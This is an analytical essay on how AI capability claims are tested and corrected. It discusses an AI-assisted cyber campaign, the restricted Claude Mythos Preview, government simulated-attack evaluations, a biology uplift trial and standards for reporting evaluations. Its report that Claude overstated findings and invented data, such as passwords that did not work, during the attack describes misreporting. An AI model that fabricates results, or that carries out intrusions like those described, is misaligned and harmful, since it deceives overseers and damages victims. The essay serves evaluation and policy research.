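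The strongest of these objections is the lack of traces, which left outsiders to rely on Anthropic's word, much as they had to rely on Microsoft's about its unreleased version of GPT-4. But traces would have confirmed only that the attack happened, not how much of it the AI did. Checking that would require Claude's session records, which probably contain stolen data and details that other attackers could use. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish those records, though it could have shown them to an independent investigator.

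Beaumont's point about existing tools casts doubt on how new the attack was, but not on whether it happened. It is also not very reassuring, because the ability to automate such attacks may have been more widespread than Anthropic's report implied. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT.

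The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret. In two examples from the report, Claude worked for between one and six hours, while a person spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing and approving. The human share of the time in those examples was between 1% and 14%. But people chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead with each break-in, and the time they spent doesn't measure how much those decisions mattered.

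Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds.

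These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but they don't confirm how autonomous it was. The report also doesn't compare the campaign with what the same group could have done without Claude, so it can't show how much uplift the AI provided.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software before models with similar abilities became widespread.

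The programmer Willison (2026) supported the precaution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus called the model "incrementally better than previous recent models" and objected that Anthropic had tested it with some normal protections switched off.

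### Could small models find the same flaws?

Schneier's claim relied on work by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight much smaller models the pieces of code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in another system, OpenBSD.

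Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. The original test also had no equivalent of Kosinski's true-belief controls. A reader suggested showing the models the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed, and Fort ran this test on six models, three times each, and published the results. The models identified the flawed code in all 18 attempts but correctly judged the fixed code safe in only six, and only one model was right every time.

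Such a tool would be hard to use on a large program. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones, it would raise 667 alarms per 1,000 functions, of which one would be real. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the fixed function closely resembles the flawed one, but someone would have to measure it.

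*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to expose their weaknesses), describes a harder test in which the security company Semgrep gave other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Yet AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple harness with small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The two results are compatible if the harness matters a great deal, which is AISLE's main argument. The essay notes that AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way.

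The Decoder announced that the "myth of Claude Mythos" was crumbling, but its article says that the replications challenged only the idea that no other model could find these flaws, not Mythos's overall performance. Fort says that his experiments do not show small models finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack by themselves, and he thinks Mythos may have a real advantage in turning flaws into attacks.

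If small models were just as good, the danger would be more immediate, because anyone can download some of the models Fort tested. Criminals would already have the ability that Anthropic was trying to keep from them, which would be a good argument that restricting Mythos achieves little.

### Was Mythos near the trend?

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport used a single benchmark to argue that Mythos was ordinary progress. Mythos scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, an improvement he considered solid but incremental. But the failure rate also roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. One benchmark with little room left for higher scores can't show whether the improvement is better described as incremental or as a halving of failures.

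Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and assessed two abilities separately. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of the 41 browser flaws in one benchmark, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Epoch AI also found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

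The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Results also varied between programs. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser, 271 of which the essay attributes to Mythos. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the publicity "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

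Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a leap was well supported for exploiting flaws but only partly supported for finding them. The critics were right to ask for comparisons with older models, but Marcus was wrong to call Mythos merely incremental if he meant exploitation too. Being on trend would also be poor evidence that the model was safe. Before Mythos, the UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model on trend can complete tasks about six times as long as the best model could a year earlier.

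### Two tests of a simulated attack

The AI Security Institute also tested Mythos independently. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

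The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for Mythos. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. The institute warned against concluding that AI can't attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the simulation. The test therefore provided little evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

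A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts and, according to Epoch AI, never completed Cooling Tower.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower matters more, because it shows that the earlier failure did not reflect a lasting limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received the newer version on April 7, so the first evaluation apparently understated the capabilities of a model already in use.

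Both evaluations probably understate what these models could do with more computing power, since the institute found that performance was still improving at the budget limit. They may also overstate what the models could do on a real network with people defending it, so correcting for only one of these would be misleading.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the main worry is that AI could help people without training do dangerous laboratory work. Models score well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner can follow a model's advice in a laboratory.

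*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human help on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

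| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

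The interval is so wide because its width depends mainly on the number of successes. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

where 4 and 5 are the successes and 77 and 76 the participants. The small numbers dominate. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 3.6 in each direction, or an interval of roughly 0.22 to 2.8. If 40 and 50 people had succeeded instead of 4 and 5, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run only from about 0.6 to 1.03.

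Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core sequence with AI and 12% without it, and the trial showed that both rates were far too high. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. That ratio lies inside the trial's interval, so the result was only weak evidence against the predicted effect of AI.

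The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. So even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would most likely have found "no significant difference".

The team later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps. People with AI also got further in the procedures and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. These analyses suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely. However, the combined estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the team chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished.

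These results come from beginners using mid-2025 models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Better models or more skilled users could do better, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

### Weak evidence of danger and evidence of safety

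Showing that the evidence for a danger was faulty only removes a reason to believe the danger exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could seriously help attackers, and a company's report raises this to 40%. If the report turns out to be worthless, the estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. To go lower, the person needs a negative result from a test that would probably have detected the danger. The Cooling Tower failure was not such a result, and the biology trial would probably have detected only very large effects. Even a good test covers only the abilities that someone thought to look for, and some abilities may appear abruptly in later models.

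The drop from 40% to 10% may not change what anyone should do. Suppose a precaution has a burden of 1 unit and the harm it is meant to prevent is 20 units. If the precaution works completely, it is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. The table also shows a precaution that prevents only half of the harm.

| Probability of harm | Expected harm prevented, fully effective | Expected harm prevented, half effective |
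|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The correction cuts the probability of the danger to a quarter, but a fully effective precaution still prevents twice as much harm as it costs. At a probability of 10%, a half-effective one breaks even. AISLE's results matter for Anthropic's decision, even though they don't make Mythos safe, because restricting one model prevents less harm the more easily attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere.

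A critic who corrects an alarming claim should say whether the new estimate is low enough to change the decision about releasing the model. A company may have exaggerated the danger and still have been right to withhold the model.

### The cost of false alarms

The same calculation can favour the sceptics. If the downside of the precaution is 4 instead of 1, the precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 20%, so the correction from 40% to 10% reverses the decision. Restrictions can block legitimate work. Software projects outside Anthropic's programme could not use Mythos to find their own flaws, and filters that block dangerous biology questions can also block students and researchers. Warnings also take time to handle. In May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.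 Repeated false alarms may make people less likely to believe a true one.

Developers can also gain from alarming claims. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors. A warning that a model is dangerously good at finding software flaws also advertises the model to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. Marcus wrote of the Mythos announcement that "we were played".

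The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up sales to the general public by restricting the model, and its critics had interests too. AISLE sells a competing approach, and Schneier advises AISLE, according to the penetration tester's essay. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to the AI Security Institute's tests than to either company's account.

The size of the harm also needs evidence, because anyone can justify a precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Raising the estimated harm from 20 to 20,000 times the burden of the precaution lowers the probability needed to justify it from 5% to 0.005%. Even if a danger could be tested in repeated independent trials, it would take about 60,000 trials in a row without harm to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 0.005%.

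## Whether repeated deflation breeds complacency

Some researchers worry that corrections can also make people ignore a real danger. People who keep reading that AI has fallen short may underestimate it and prepare too little for what it can do.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) raised this worry with other natural language processing researchers. He uses "underclaiming" for research claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

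### Old failures cited as current

One of Bowman's examples is the 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to a reading test. Their best system scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same version, with half the earlier error rate. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The study was poor support for a claim about systems in 2020, although GSM-NoOp later showed that the weakness had not disappeared.

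Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing existing models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of common-sense reasoning. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed in almost the same way, scored 96%.

Other papers misread tests that consist only of questions a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up of them, so the score doesn't measure how capable the model is. Bowman found researchers citing low scores on such tests as evidence that language models ignore negation.

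He thinks underclaiming does two kinds of harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more powerful systems, because people need to see progress coming well in advance to avoid "complacency".

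Bowman's examples show that researchers underclaimed, but not that anyone prepared less because of it. For repeated corrections to have that effect, four things must be true:

1. People hear the corrections.
2. They lower their opinion of AI in general, not just of the claim that someone corrected.
3. They don't raise it again as systems improve.
4. They prepare less as a result.

Suppose each of these conditions holds for half of the people for whom the previous one held. Corrections would then leave only one person in 16 less prepared, though that might still matter a great deal if that person sets AI policy.

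### GPT-5's launch

The lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how officials and commentators use a disappointment. Much of the disappointment had little to do with testing, so this was not a deflationary follow-up in the usual sense. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blames a faulty system for routing questions between models, tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the model's personality. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o after users complained that the new model was colder. None of this was evidence that AI progress had slowed, and GPT-5 was on trend on METR's time-horizon chart.

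David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said these narratives had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other. This was reasonable evidence against that scenario but little evidence about the speed of progress, because models can stay close together while all of them improve faster. Sacks also called AGI "overhyped", though he allowed that the situation "could change".

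Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that one disappointing model from one company cannot show that further major progress is years away. He also criticises a New York Times essay in which Gary Marcus argued that GPT-5 "demands a rethink of government policies and investments". Marcus has said elsewhere that he expects AGI in roughly eight to 15 years, but the essay gave no such estimate, and Mowshowitz doubts that its readers would have guessed he thought AGI could be so close.

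These examples support the first two premises for a few prominent people. Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same news. In his post *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, as writing that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 "are fooling themselves".

There is much less evidence that the launch led the government to prepare less, because the relevant policies came first. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. GPT-5 came out six months later. Transformer feared that the launch would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security", but they may already have felt secure and welcomed a new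 argument for a policy they preferred.

The same caution applies to Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking". 9to5Mac reported that people widely cited it as proof about today's language models, so it reached commentators. Some of them did not generalise from it; Simon Willison, in a post linking to Marcus's defence of the paper, treated it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose models' failings. Press coverage doesn't show that the paper changed any policy, and Stanford's subheading that AGI "will be foreseeable" doesn't show that anyone who read it stopped worrying.

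### Officials who changed their minds

Some people do fail to update their views as models improve. Researchers still cite outdated findings, and many abstracts generalize about AI from tests of old models. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies partly on models' weak scores on the ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The forecast may be right, but such scores are poor support for a prediction several years ahead. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series.

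The US government, however, revised its view quickly. Platformer reported that by May 2026, nine months after Sacks's statement, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack software had led officials to discuss a formal review of new models before release. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show the government their models early. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but he quotes the New York Times on the planned review.

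Sacks, who was no longer AI czar, changed his mind less. After GPT-5.5 also completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, he said in The Tribune's *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* that it was "time to demystify Mythos". He accepted that such models would change both attack and defence but denied that they were a "doomsday device".

Concern was also growing outside the administration. Platformer describes a public backlash against data centres that put Trump at odds with his supporters. In January, Sacks had complained that too much pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). In April, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, reported that Trump had endorsed an AI "kill switch". Some of this concern may have little to do with AI's capabilities, since people can oppose a data centre because it raises their electricity bills.

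Concern rose quickly after Mythos, which would be surprising if years of corrections had left people unable to take AI seriously. Corrections may still have delayed preparation, and officials who start planning a review after a dangerous model exists have already lost time. But the administration dropped the earlier testing rules for its own reasons, so corrections are not an obvious explanation for the delay.

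### Experts who expected too little

Forecasting provides more systematic evidence that informed people underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts. The median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In earlier work, the institute found that specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had underestimated scores on three other benchmarks.

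*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within a year of the report. One event is weak evidence, but it points the same way as the benchmark scores.

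These errors don't show that corrections caused the low forecasts. Forecasters may simply be cautious about extending steep trends. Experts have also expected too much of AI. Before the laboratory trial with novices, they greatly overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks with AI, and a general habit of dismissing AI would not explain that mistake. Perhaps experts tend to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate what ordinary people will achieve with the same models, though one trial is not enough to establish this.

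### Lessons from tornado warnings

Researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer in disaster warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good case for testing whether false alarms make people complacent.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that when an area's share of false alarms rose by one standard deviation, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29%. This is the most worrying result, but we cannot tell from casualty figures whether people died because they ignored a warning.

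Surveys come closer to answering that question, but their results disagree. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether residents took protective action but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if the rate affects behaviour by making people distrust warnings. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act, but the question was about a hypothetical tornado.

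Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate was not linked to whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn ran a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed the aid's advice less when 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). However, lowering the rate slightly made no significant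 difference. LeClerc and Joslyn described their results as evidence of a moderate cry-wolf effect, while Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against one. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecasts improved compliance and decisions.

These results apply only loosely to AI. Tornado warnings come from a public agency with nothing to sell, and people who receive one are supposed to do something specific within minutes. Capability claims come from competing companies, and readers may never find out whether the claims were true. AI also becomes more powerful every few months, unlike tornadoes, so an outdated opinion of AI is likely to be further from the truth.

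This research is about the damage done by false alarms, not corrections. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false. The effects researchers did find therefore support people who blame exaggerated claims at least as much as those who blame the critics. In AI, the effects of false claims and corrections are harder to separate, because people often learn from a correction that a claim was false.

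Studies of other warnings suggest that critics should still be careful. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts two cases. Experts later considered a 1976 evacuation in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed, while officials who failed to warn people about New Zealand's Whakaari volcano in 2019 faced lasting criticism. By analogy, a critic who wrongly dismisses a danger could lose more trust than a company that exaggerates one.

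An experiment with search engines bears on whether distrust spreads from one claim to others. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources lowered people's ratings of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47, while Google's milder notice that results were "changing quickly" had no effect. The drop was small, and the experiment did not involve claims about AI. But it suggests that a general claim such as "AI can't reason" might reduce trust in sound results more than a specific one such as "this model had seen the answers".

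### The case against exaggeration

Many critics of AI hype would accept that people can become complacent, but they would blame the original exaggeration. In their view, keeping quiet about a false claim postpones the loss of trust and makes it worse.

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader who thinks AGI may well be near, put the actual share at about 40% when the deadline came, and concluded that people should give less weight to Anthropic's projections. Bowman similarly says that extreme scepticism about new results is rational if disappointment usually follows impressive scores.

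Corrections can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Someone who learns that OpenAI overstated GPT-4's rank on the bar exam has good reason to lower their opinion of the model. They would be complacent only if they then underestimated it relative to the evidence. Openness may also help, since *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source.

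The critics also argue that hype misdirects policy, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complains that talk of a race to AGI lets governments "sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect the public. An article in Lawfare warns that if superintelligence seems only three years away, states can justify almost anything to reach it first, from nationalising laboratories to excluding foreign researchers. It argues that a longer timeline gives policymakers and researchers time to prepare better.

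These are good reasons to correct false claims, but they also assume that governments will use the extra time. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that expecting AGI in 15 years instead of six should make little difference to what people do now. He thinks their plans should change if the chance of very rapid progress changes a lot, for example if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. By this reasoning, Marcus's own estimate of eight to 15 years is a reason to start preparing. His essay would do harm if readers took "not by 2027" to mean "not for decades".

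Bowman and the critics of hype disagree less than they seem to, because he asks researchers to hold negative results to the same standard of evidence as positive ones, not to publish fewer of them.

### How to measure the effect

Neither Bowman's paper nor the research on disaster warnings measures whether correcting AI claims makes people prepare less. A randomised experiment could, and Fields (2025) is a useful model. That study randomly assigned 347 people to one of two kinds of tornado warning and showed each person three simulated warnings. A version for AI could use five groups.

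| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Accurate claim | A modest, accurate report of what a model can do |
| Exaggerated claim | An overstated report, with no correction |
| Narrow correction | The overstated report, then a correction limited to that model and test |
| Broad correction | The overstated report, then a correction saying that AI lacks the ability |
| Own discovery | The overstated report, then a chance to try the model and see it fail |

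Participants would go through this three times over several weeks, with a different claim each time. Everyone would then read the same independent evidence that a newer model has the disputed ability. Researchers would check what participants remembered and ask them to estimate abilities that no correction had mentioned, both before and after the new evidence. Finally, participants would divide real money between a precaution against AI risks and another good cause. This would test all four premises, except for whether people come across corrections in ordinary life.

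If the groups that read corrections ended up believing the same as the group that read the accurate claim, the corrections would only have undone the exaggeration. If they believed less than that group and gave less to the precaution, that would be evidence of complacency. If the group that discovered the failure for itself lost just as much confidence, the exaggeration would explain the loss better than the correction would.

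The experiment would need about 1,560 participants per group, or 7,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of people who fund the precaution. Groups the size of those in Fields's study could reliably detect only falls of about 15 percentage points or more. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with officials and their staff, who may react differently from the public and whose reactions matter more.

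Existing surveys could add some evidence from outside the laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question the institute first asked in summer 2025. If the institute also asked which corrections people had read, it could compare how views changed among those who had read many and those who had read few. The comparison could not prove that corrections caused any difference, because people who already doubt AI are probably more likely to read them.

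## Reporting that survives re-examination

Researchers would have less need to correct capability claims if the original reports included enough information to check them. Most of the information missing from the disputed claims would have taken little extra work to supply. The table lists ten steps and the problem each one addresses.

| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Write down the plan before the test | Researchers pick the most striking result afterwards |
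| Name the model version, test date and settings | Readers apply the result to a different model |
| Publish the prompts and raw outputs | Nobody else can check the success rate or the marking |
| Report an exact score and a continuous one | The scoring rule creates or hides a jump |
| Include altered questions and controls | The model passes by memory or a shortcut |
| Name the comparison group | A weak group makes the model's rank look high |
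| Check for contamination and audit the answer key | Leaked answers raise scores and wrong keys usually lower them |
| Use more than one harness | The model gets credit or blame for its software |
| Invite an independent rerun | The claim depends on one team's word |
| Say when to test again | People cite the finding after it has expired |

Some of these steps take only a sentence. A report on a hypothetical Model X could state that researchers tested the March 3 version on April 10, with extended reasoning on, no tools and one attempt per question.

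A second scoring rule can reveal a difference that the first one hid. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model chose one right answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35% on the test designers' version, which required models to find every right answer. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

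Comparisons between models and people are also easy to get wrong. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which made the results much more informative. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. But the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption.

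To audit an answer key, reviewers should choose questions at random from the whole set, including ones that models got right. If they check 60 questions from a large benchmark and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions are faulty.

Good test design can sometimes make a second harness unnecessary. GSM8K's designers gave their model a calculator, but other testers might not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 6, which the scoring program calculates.

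### Error bars

Model X scored 85% on 200 questions, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. The chance error comes from which questions happened to be on the test and which answers the model happened to give.

Repeating the test reduces only the second kind of chance. Suppose Model X always solves 140 of the questions and has an even chance on each of the other 60. The variance of a single answer, 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, then consists of 0.0525 from differences between questions and 0.075 from the model's own randomness. After K runs, the standard error is

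√((0.0525 + 0.075/K) / 200)

Running a 200-question test ten times reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.7, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.6. A team that treated its ten runs as 2,000 separate questions would wrongly report 0.8. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would give a standard error of 0.8 with about the same amount of computing, but someone would have to write the extra questions.

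Repeated runs are useful because they distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves each task half the time. Both score 50%, but a user could rely on the first model for some tasks and on the second for none.

Related questions provide less information than separate ones. Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, each about a single legal case. A model that misunderstands a case will probably get several of its questions wrong. The standard error grows by a factor of

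√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 4.4, and the interval widens to about 76% to 94%. Altered questions form such groups, because several versions of a story share most of their wording.

When two models take the same test, researchers should compare their answers question by question. Suppose a rival scores 88%. If it solved everything Model X solved and six more questions, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time between equally good models. If it solved 18 questions that Model X missed but missed 12 that Model X solved, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 36% of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the individual answers to tell the cases apart.

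None of these intervals allows for leaked questions or a faulty answer key. Adding more questions of the same quality would narrow the intervals but leave those errors in place.

### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish a dated plan, before they see the results, with the questions, metric and comparison group they will use. This makes it harder to search through thousands of combinations of tasks and metrics and report only the most dramatic result.

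A good plan also specifies what each result would mean. In an example from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would lead to more testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes an advance plan and readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the test begins.

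Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their study of papers that test old models, which lets readers see where they departed from the plan. The plan included their failed prediction about negative results, so readers could have noticed if they had left it out. They had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token, and they disclosed the change. They also replaced a planned check, which used three other ways of weighting the capability index, with a comparison of their results against a different ranking of models.

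### Independent reruns

The easiest independent check is to regrade the published answers, which can reveal grading errors like those in the MIT study. Rerunning the same questions on the same version of the model can reveal a lucky result or an undisclosed setting, but only if the developer keeps that version available. Testing the model on new questions is the best check for contamination.

These checks are still needed when a commercial service does the testing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, explains that outsiders who rely on such a service's report still depend on the developer being honest and complete. No vendor offers results with cryptographic proof that the test was run as described, and such proof would not show that the questions were good.

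Sceptics could also review a test before anyone runs it. A critic who checked Apple's River Crossing puzzles beforehand might well have noticed that some had no solution.

### What the main standards require

Several groups have turned this kind of advice into checklists. Besides the three discussed above, Wei, Paskov and colleagues published one in 2025 for human baselines, which are the scores of people who take the same test as a model.

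| Standard | Intended for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI (Gringras and Salahshoor) | Papers that test existing models | 13 items, including the exact version, date, reasoning mode, tools, prompts, number of runs, and conclusions that match the evidence |
| Recommendations by Bean and colleagues | People who design benchmarks | Eight recommendations, including a clear definition of the ability, representative questions, contamination checks, statistics and an analysis of errors |
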